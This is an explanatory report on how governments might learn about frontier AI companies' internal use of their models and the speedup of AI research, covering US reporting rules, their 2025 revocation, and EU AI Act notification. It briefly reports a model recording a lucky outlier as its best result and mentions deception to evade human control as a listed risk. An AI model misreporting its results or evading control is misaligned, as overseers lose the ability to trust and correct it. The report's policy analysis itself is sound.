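# Reporting to governments on AI companies' internal use of AI and the speedup of their research

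## What governments cannot see inside AI companies

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also use their own models heavily, to write software and run experiments, and much of that work goes into building the next model. Using an AI system for real work inside the company that built it is usually called internal deployment, whether or not the public can use the system too. A government can learn about a product by buying it, but it has to rely mostly on what the company tells it about a system that never leaves the company. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the United States and Europe have tried in several ways to make developers report on parts of their internal deployment.

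Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the same definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this excludes models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also available to customers. The objection seems right, because a model that helps to train its successor can keep doing so after it goes on sale.

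### From training to release

A model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the data well. Post-training then turns this predictor into a usable assistant. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it passes a test. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international scientific review of that name, improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training. One pretrained model can therefore yield several successively stronger versions, and staff can start using each one immediately.

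Several laws set their reporting thresholds in training compute, the total computation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. These thresholds leave out whatever the developer does with the model after training. Running the model takes more computation, called inference compute, which grows with use. A company can get far more out of a model without any further training by running ten thousand copies of it or letting each copy reason for longer.

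During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, which it tests and may put to work. Early signs in the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview pointed to very strong general abilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, because it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage company infrastructure. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

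The public found out by accident thirty days later. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access customers. It formally announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks after internal use began, and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In the meantime, the most capable model in Anthropic's latest public risk report was the older Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who consulted that report in March to judge the company's strongest system was reading about an older model.

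Some officials knew more than the public because Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, before release. But testing the model could not show them what the company's own staff were doing with it.

Six weeks of internal use before release is not unusually long. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and he finds signs of internal use before release for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. He also points out that a company may never release a model it uses internally. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release the model and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees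 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

By late November the gap between unreleased and public models had apparently widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These sources are anonymous, so readers have to take the size of the gap on trust. A developer may hold a model back because it judges the model too dangerous to sell, or because it wants to keep an advantage to itself, a possibility Stix and colleagues had raised in 2025.

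The internal version of a model may also differ from the one outsiders eventually get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Testing the public chatbot would reveal little about a system with those permissions.

### The stages of AI research

Much of the concern about internal use is that companies will use AI to make better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. In its rough breakdown of the work, staff first choose an idea and decide how much scarce computing time it deserves. They then design an experiment to test whether the idea works, write the code, fix its bugs and inefficiencies, and monitor the run, which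 may crash. Finally, they interpret the results. Companies tend to employ research scientists to choose ideas, design experiments and interpret results, and research engineers to write the code and run the experiments, though the roles overlap considerably.

AI can do part of the work at any of these stages. In coding, a researcher describes what an experiment needs and the model writes the program. During a run, the model monitors the systems involved. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. AI can also make training material. One employee at the workshop was using it to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. In analysis, the model reads the results and drafts a conclusion, and when researchers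 choose ideas, it proposes what to try next.

Automation of AI research has started with engineering. The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideas, up to strategy and leadership. They warn that data about the tasks at the top may appear only shortly before full automation.

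In April 2026, Mythos Preview could do some parts of AI research better than others. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, where Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that this work would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. The model was less good at judging its own ideas, and its conclusions were overconfident. Anthropic's staff saw a similar weakness when a user asked the model to optimise some code. It ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them reruns of identical code, and recorded a lucky outlier as its new best result. These findings are already old by the standards of the field. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by early September OpenAI was saying its systems could do a well-defined research task of a few days with some human steering.

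Anyone who claims that AI does some percentage of a company's research should say which stage of the research they mean and what they are counting. Writing 90% of the lines of code is very different from making 90% of the decisions about what to try.

### Uplift, speedup and the loop

Productivity uplift is how much more a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. Research speedup is how much faster AI progress as a whole is than it would be without AI. People often confuse the two, but research speedup is usually smaller.

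Part of the reason is arithmetic that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project then runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would run at most twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

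Two further limits apply to AI research in particular. Promising ideas need large experiments, which take the same time on chips however quickly the code was written. Returns to research effort also diminish, so twice the effort produces less than twice the progress. In Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, surveyed staff reported an uplift of about four times, from which the company estimated that overall progress was running less than twice as fast. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it still did not believe that its research was moving at double speed. Uplift and overall speedup are different quantities, although neither figure is firm, since the first rests on staff impressions and the second is the company's estimate of its own progress.

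Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The loop requires each new generation to speed up research again. If AI only made a developer's work a constant 50% faster, progress would be quicker but steady. Toner and colleagues found experts split on whether the loop will happen. Some expected the gains to compound into explosive growth in capability. Others expected the compounding to fade, or thought that tasks AI cannot do would hold the rest back, or that research would keep creating new kinds of work for people. The workshop also found that new evidence may not settle the question in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's data.

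It would be a mistake to wait for full automation before paying attention. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in its criticism of a risk report by Anthropic that AI research could accelerate substantially while people are still doing some of it.

### Why the outside signals come late

Most people judge AI companies' progress by their product releases, but a company chooses how long to use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI used a model called Astra internally while it held back general release over cybersecurity concerns. In a September post quoted by Liberty, the head of OpenAI's Codex team said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage during that period, and that his team had moved some of its plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of his own products, and he has good reason to be positive about them. But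 if he is roughly right, outsiders could see the acceleration only when the products shipped.

Governments also learn little from company accounts. These give totals for computing and staff after the period has ended, and they do not normally show how much inference compute a company's own researchers use. A private company may publish no accounts. In remarks repeated by R&D World, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave recursive self-improvement as a reason to stay private for longer, saying that a faster expected takeoff strengthens the case for delaying a stock listing. Hiring is also a late signal because, as Toner and colleagues point out, a company could sideline its human researchers well before it changes whom it hires or fires.

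Governments can learn even less from national economic statistics. These record firms' sales, investment and employment, and a model used internally to speed up research generates no sales until it leads to a product. How long that takes is disputed. AI that excels at AI research may need a lot of new data and trial and error before it is useful in other fields, such as manufacturing. Governments would then have some time to respond, but only if they knew that companies had such AI. If its skills transfer easily, the first visible effect could be very large.

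Accidents sometimes reveal which AI models a company is running internally. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such accidents can expose this information quickly, but they also do considerable harm.

Governments can see more inside other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear plants, where US inspectors sit on site with live monitoring data, and with new drugs, whose makers must submit trial protocols before and during testing. Information about AI companies' internal systems mostly comes out when the companies choose to release it.

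### Four things a government could ask to know

Discussions of reporting tend to conflate four kinds of information that can vary independently. For example, an AI system might write nearly all of a developer's code while a shortage of chips keeps progress slow, or a developer might have a highly capable model but hardly use it.

Capability levels are what a company's strongest systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them that way. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores relevant to AI research, and any jump in capability beyond the public models in areas such as cyber-offence. These scores are becoming less useful. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Capability information would help a government decide when to warn banks, hospitals and network operators to strengthen their defences.

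The share of work done by AI depends on how the company operates, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cautions that benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A government would learn more by asking which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. With the answers, it could decide whether to require more human review of how new models are developed.

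Research speedup is the hardest of the four to measure and perhaps the most useful for planning. It affects how often a government should revise its rules and how quickly it must build up its own testing staff.

Governments also cannot see which systems a company deploys internally, how those systems relate to its public ones, who may use them and under what safeguards. With this information, a government could identify which models to test and which to help protect from theft.

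All of this information is commercially sensitive, and publishing it could do harm. Charnock and colleagues observe that if a company revealed it was shifting much of its computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. They propose publishing summaries and sending the details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers.

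## The 2023 US duty to report large training runs, and its repeal in 2025

President Joe Biden made the earliest of these attempts on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on almost every aspect of AI. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models and from owners of the largest computing clusters. The instruction was addressed to the Secretary, so companies did not have to report anything until Commerce acted on it.

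### Who had to report, and on what

The duty to report on models covered any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Because intent was enough, a company would have to report before training began, whether or not it meant to sell the model.

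The text in the Federal Register (2023) required these companies to keep the government informed about what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and how they guarded them, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, and what they had done about the problems. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

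The duty on clusters was wider, covering any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, including those that trained no models themselves. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order left Commerce to define "large enough", but set interim thresholds. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, were networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

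The model and cluster thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, reaches the general model threshold in

10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run well below their peak because chips spend time waiting for data, and at 40% of peak the same run takes about 29 days. The cluster reports would therefore have given the government a list of everyone able to train a reportable model in roughly a month. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would pass it in under 17 minutes at peak.

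Few companies had anything near this scale in 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, calculated that the threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. It also cited a rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. At that speed, a reportable cluster needed about 50,000 H100s. The rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the cluster needed about 100,000. An administration official reportedly said the government had set the model threshold to exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

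### Could a Korean War statute carry the duty?

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or a statute grants the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could steer industry towards military needs. The Act's core power, in Title I, lets a president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers. As Lawfare notes, Biden's AI order instead drew on Title VII, which contains a milder power to gather information.

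Section 705 of that title allows the president to require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The president can also use these powers to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Over the decades, Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

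Republicans objected within weeks. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In February 2024, 20 states led by the Utah Attorney General argued in a letter that the Act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology.

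At a hearing the following month, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, said that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end. She was right that nothing in the order itself would have ended the duty. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. Mace also cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government list of large AI clusters would give foreign hackers a list of targets.

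Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal case against the duty in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center paper. She argued that Section 705 lets the president collect information only to administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure supplies needed for national defence. Earlier presidents had mostly used the Act to address tangible shortages, such as those of rare minerals, ventilators and vaccines. In her view, AI was not in short supply, so the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation. Mehra thought courts might require a closer connection between the order and the Act's purpose. They might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so.

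Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, had already argued the opposite for the Institute for Law & AI. He conceded that a standing duty was new. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. But nothing in the Act forbids a survey that continues indefinitely. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes not closely related to weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock thought critics could reasonably call the duty bad policy, but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

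Bullock has the stronger argument about the wording of section 705, and Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly find authority for disclosure there. Her objection is strongest against the order's general discussion of fraud, bias and lost jobs, and weaker against section 4.2, which focuses on weapons, hacking and stolen model weights. She also thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defence against foreign adversaries. The two writers disagree mainly about how closely each demand for information must be tied to a specific defence need. In reports on internal use, a government could easily tie a question about stolen weights to national defence, but Mehra's test would make it harder to justify asking what share of a company's research is done by AI.

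### One survey and an unfinished rule

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is best known for export controls but also surveys industries that matter to defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The survey was a single request, and the bureau needed a regulation to collect information on an ongoing basis, as the order required.

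The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule on 11 September 2024, in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months of the notification's due date. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

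The bureau also changed the thresholds for clusters. It raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre, and specified that rated computing power should exclude sparsity, which ruled out the higher of the two H100 figures. Models trained mainly on biological data would get a separate survey. The bureau defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a developer could not leave them out of its total.

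The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. According to Bullock, companies that ignored the rule could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

To justify using the Defense Production Act, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software would increasingly build these models into their products. The bureau said the government therefore needed to know whether American companies were producing enough suitable models, whether the models worked reliably, and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. The government also needed to prepare for adversaries who used such models. This argument links the reports to defence more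 directly than the order's critics acknowledged, though the bureau presented the reports mainly as a way to support military suppliers.

None of the leading AI companies that commented on the proposal opposed mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and wanted limits on what it could do with the answers. Bullock thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because any challenge would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule.

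The bureau did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. At the end of October, Bullock still expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy from mid-November. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and a little over four months after the bureau had published its proposal.

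### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 executive actions. He justified the cancellations by saying that the previous administration had embedded unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical practices in the government, and gave examples from diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. The order mentions AI only in the titles of revoked orders, and Trump gave no specific reason for ending the reporting duty.

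Trump gave a reason specific to AI three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for systems free from ideological bias. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Until they finished, the agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. Trump used harsher language in December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he described the revoked order as his predecessor's attempt to "paralyze this industry".

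That later text links the revocation to the order of 23 January, but it had already happened on 20 January, as Trump told Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Neither January order includes the argument that the Defense Production Act was too narrow to support the reporting duty. The legal dispute was never resolved because the duty no longer existed.

The revocation removed the interim thresholds, the purpose of the proposed rule, and the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports. By then, Commerce had only one survey and a draft rule, and companies had never begun to file regular reports.

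Section 705 survived because Trump's orders left intact the powers that statutes give to agencies, and this power comes from the Defense Production Act. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In December Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and a bill would add five more years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump used the Act in October to raise oil production, so it was apparently still in force after the September deadline.

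The bureau also still conducts industry surveys. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the bureau and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. While the Act remains in force, a president could therefore order a new survey of AI developers without waiting for Congress. An order for regular reports would revive the disagreement between Bullock and Mehra.

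### What Commerce could have learned about internal use

Companies answered the January 2024 survey. In its notice of the proposed rule, the bureau confirmed that it had collected information on the topics in Biden's order, and referred to companies that had completed the survey. The notice does not include their names or answers. The Act forbids publication of such business information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. This protection comes from the statute, so revoking Biden's order did not remove it. The public estimate of "between zero and 15" companies is too vague to show whether any developer had passed a threshold.

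One advantage of the duty was that it applied to training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model off the market. Anthropic would have had to report its unreleased "Model 2" if its training had passed 10^26 FLOP. The Commerce Department would have known that such a model existed or was in development, how its developer protected the weights, and what the developer's own red team had found.

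But Commerce would have learned little about how the company used the model. Neither the order nor the proposed rule listed internal deployment, the share of research done by AI, or changes in the speed of research as reporting topics. Cluster owners would have reported their total computing power without dividing it between training, serving customers and their own researchers. A developer that finished one large training run and then used the model intensively in its research for a year could have reported nothing new if it planned no further run above the threshold and no new large cluster.

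If the proposed rule had been in force and the training of Claude Mythos Preview had passed the threshold, Commerce would have heard about the training run in advance, perhaps months before it began. But no filing would have been due when Anthropic's staff started using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. The next filing date would have been 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model to the public.

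The bureau's list of topics was only a minimum, and it included a broad category for other activities or risks that concerned national security. Under that category, the bureau could have asked how many employees used an unreleased model, what the model was allowed to do, or how much of the work on its successor the model did. Biden's order also covered activities "related to" developing models, which arguably includes having one model write the training code for the next. But officials would have had to know what to ask, and companies would have had to accept that the answers mattered for defence. OpenAI's request for standardised questions suggests that it, at least, wanted a narrower system.

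### The testing agreements that remained

The government also got information through voluntary agreements with companies. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

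The agreements let CAISI test models before release and study them afterwards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased leading models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. NIST did not name the models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can test for capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other agencies take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

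CAISI's testing gives the government better evidence of what models can do than the red-team reports under Biden's order would have, because its evaluators can choose the tasks and try the model themselves instead of relying on a company's account of its own tests. The agreements might also give officials access to an unreleased model while the company's staff are already using it, a period that a quarterly report on training runs could easily miss.

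NIST's announcement covers testing, research and information-sharing, but it does not provide for regular reports on planned training runs, computing clusters or the security of weights, or address what the models do inside the companies. In 2024 Bullock complained that voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when. A further executive order in June 2026 widened voluntary review of frontier models but did not introduce licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CAISI can therefore still examine a model that a developer keeps for its own staff only if the developer is willing to share it.

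## The European Union's duty to notify the most capable models

Reporting is a legal duty in the European Union, whereas the US government now depends largely on what developers agree to share. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring it until a year later. Lawyers still disagree about whether the duty covers a model that the company never releases.

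### The threshold and the two-week limit

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can change the Act's threshold as technology develops, but it was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

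Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start before the model meets the requirement. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, explains that training on this scale takes a lot of planning and companies set aside the computing power in advance, so they can know before a run ends that the model will meet the requirement.

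The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the practical details. A developer should estimate the model's total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the total, because post-training also counts and may push the model over the threshold months later. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

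*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, had proposed that the duty should arise when a company commits resources to pretraining. It also called for the Commission to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. The guidelines define this only loosely, as "reasonably likely".

Under the guidelines, a developer should also generally count all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including computation used to generate private training data with another model, even data it later discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and exploratory research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The exclusion for exploratory research will be awkward to apply where AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves.

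### A run that is forecast to cross the line

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a developer approves a training run for a model it intends to sell in Europe. It reserves 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days from 1 February and expects to get 40% of their theoretical peak out of them. One of the two estimation methods in the guidelines is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the average share of that peak the run achieves. The Commission's own examples put the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, the rating without sparsity. The estimate is therefore

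*C* = 20,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer approves the run and estimates 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the clock starts |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 February | Training begins |
| 15 February | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 March | Last day to notify if the clock had started only at the crossing |
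| Start of April | Pretraining ends |

The forecast rule brings the deadline forward by five weeks, to a date before training starts. A developer could give the Commission less of that extra time by delaying the calculation until just before the run, although the words "without delay" would count against it. With 100,000 chips at the same efficiency, the run would pass the threshold in about three days, well before the two-week deadline.

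Estimates can also be wrong. The guidelines accept a 30% margin of error, so a developer that forecasts 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might end up slightly above the threshold without having notified anyone. It would then have two weeks to give notice, starting when it found out.

In this example, the Commission would receive a number and the calculation behind it. The developer would not have to say in the notification what the model was for or whether its own researchers would use it first. The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one pretraining run as the same model. If post-training produced a much stronger version in the summer and staff started using it in their research, the developer would apparently not have to notify the Commission again.

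### Contesting the label, and designation by the Commission

A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and its most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which it can support with benchmark results or forecasts. The most advanced models keep improving, so a training run that would have produced a leading model in 2025 may produce an ordinary one two years later. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

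Contesting the label does not suspend the developer's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to have been misleading.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists factors for this decision, starting with the model's size, training data and training compute. The Commission can therefore designate a very capable model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers may ask for a reassessment six months after designation if they have new reasons, and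 again six months after each refusal. If a company failed to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. It must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets.

All this depends on officials knowing that the model exists, and they may not know if only the company's staff use it. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to establish that a system falls under their authority but cannot compel companies to provide it until they have established that authority.

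### Does the duty apply to a model the company never releases?

The duties fall on "providers". For general-purpose models, the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

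The simplest reading is that the duty to notify covers only released models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes this view and treats research models as outside both the definition and the scope of the Act. If that is right, Anthropic never had to notify the Commission about its unreleased "Model 2".

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a web interface or as a download, and also using it internally, if the process is "essential" to supplying outsiders with a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 contains the corresponding exemption, for a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that meet neither condition. So the Commission would probably regard an unreleased model as being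 on the market if a company used it to screen customers' accounts, but probably not if the company used it only to summarise staff meetings.

AI research is a harder case. A developer could say that its current products would keep running without the internal model and that its engineers could write the training code themselves, if more slowly. The Commission could reply that a developer's business is releasing new models, so a process that produces them is essential. This reply becomes more convincing as AI does more of the work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and such a company would struggle to call the tool inessential. But the guidelines do not discuss AI research, and the meaning of "essential" has not been tested.

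*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the fullest argument that the Act covers internal use. The argument relies on the difference between a model and a system. To do useful work in a company, a model needs an interface, tools and permission to act, and these turn it into what the Act calls an AI system. Unlike models, systems fall under the Act when a company "puts them into service", which the Act defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover almost any model that staff use for real work.

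Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would then apply to a company's weaker internal systems, built on specialised models, but not to those built on its most capable general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper come to similar conclusions, but they rely on Pistillo's analysis for much of this, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Recital 97 itself weakens this argument. Its exemption for purely internal processes applies "in any case", which suggests that building a model into an internal tool is not always enough. Pistillo also suggests that "placing on the market" might include any business use inside the company, and cites the internal-processes example from the guidelines. But he leaves out the example's conditions, which narrow what it supports, and he concedes that such a wide reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The Commission's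 test, which depends on the purpose of the internal process, seems the most defensible of the three.

The Act also refers to use "in the Union" and "on the Union market", so it may not cover a model that an American developer gives only to staff in California. Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if the company shared its research results with employees in Europe, because the Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that is used in the EU. He acknowledges that it is unclear how courts will interpret the territorial wording.

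#### The research exemption

Even if internal use counts in principle, Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and deploys specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that staff use for coding and the company later sells can hardly meet that condition. A model trained only to automate AI research and never sold has the best claim to the exemption, because its only purpose is a kind of research, but it may also be the model that governments most want to know about.

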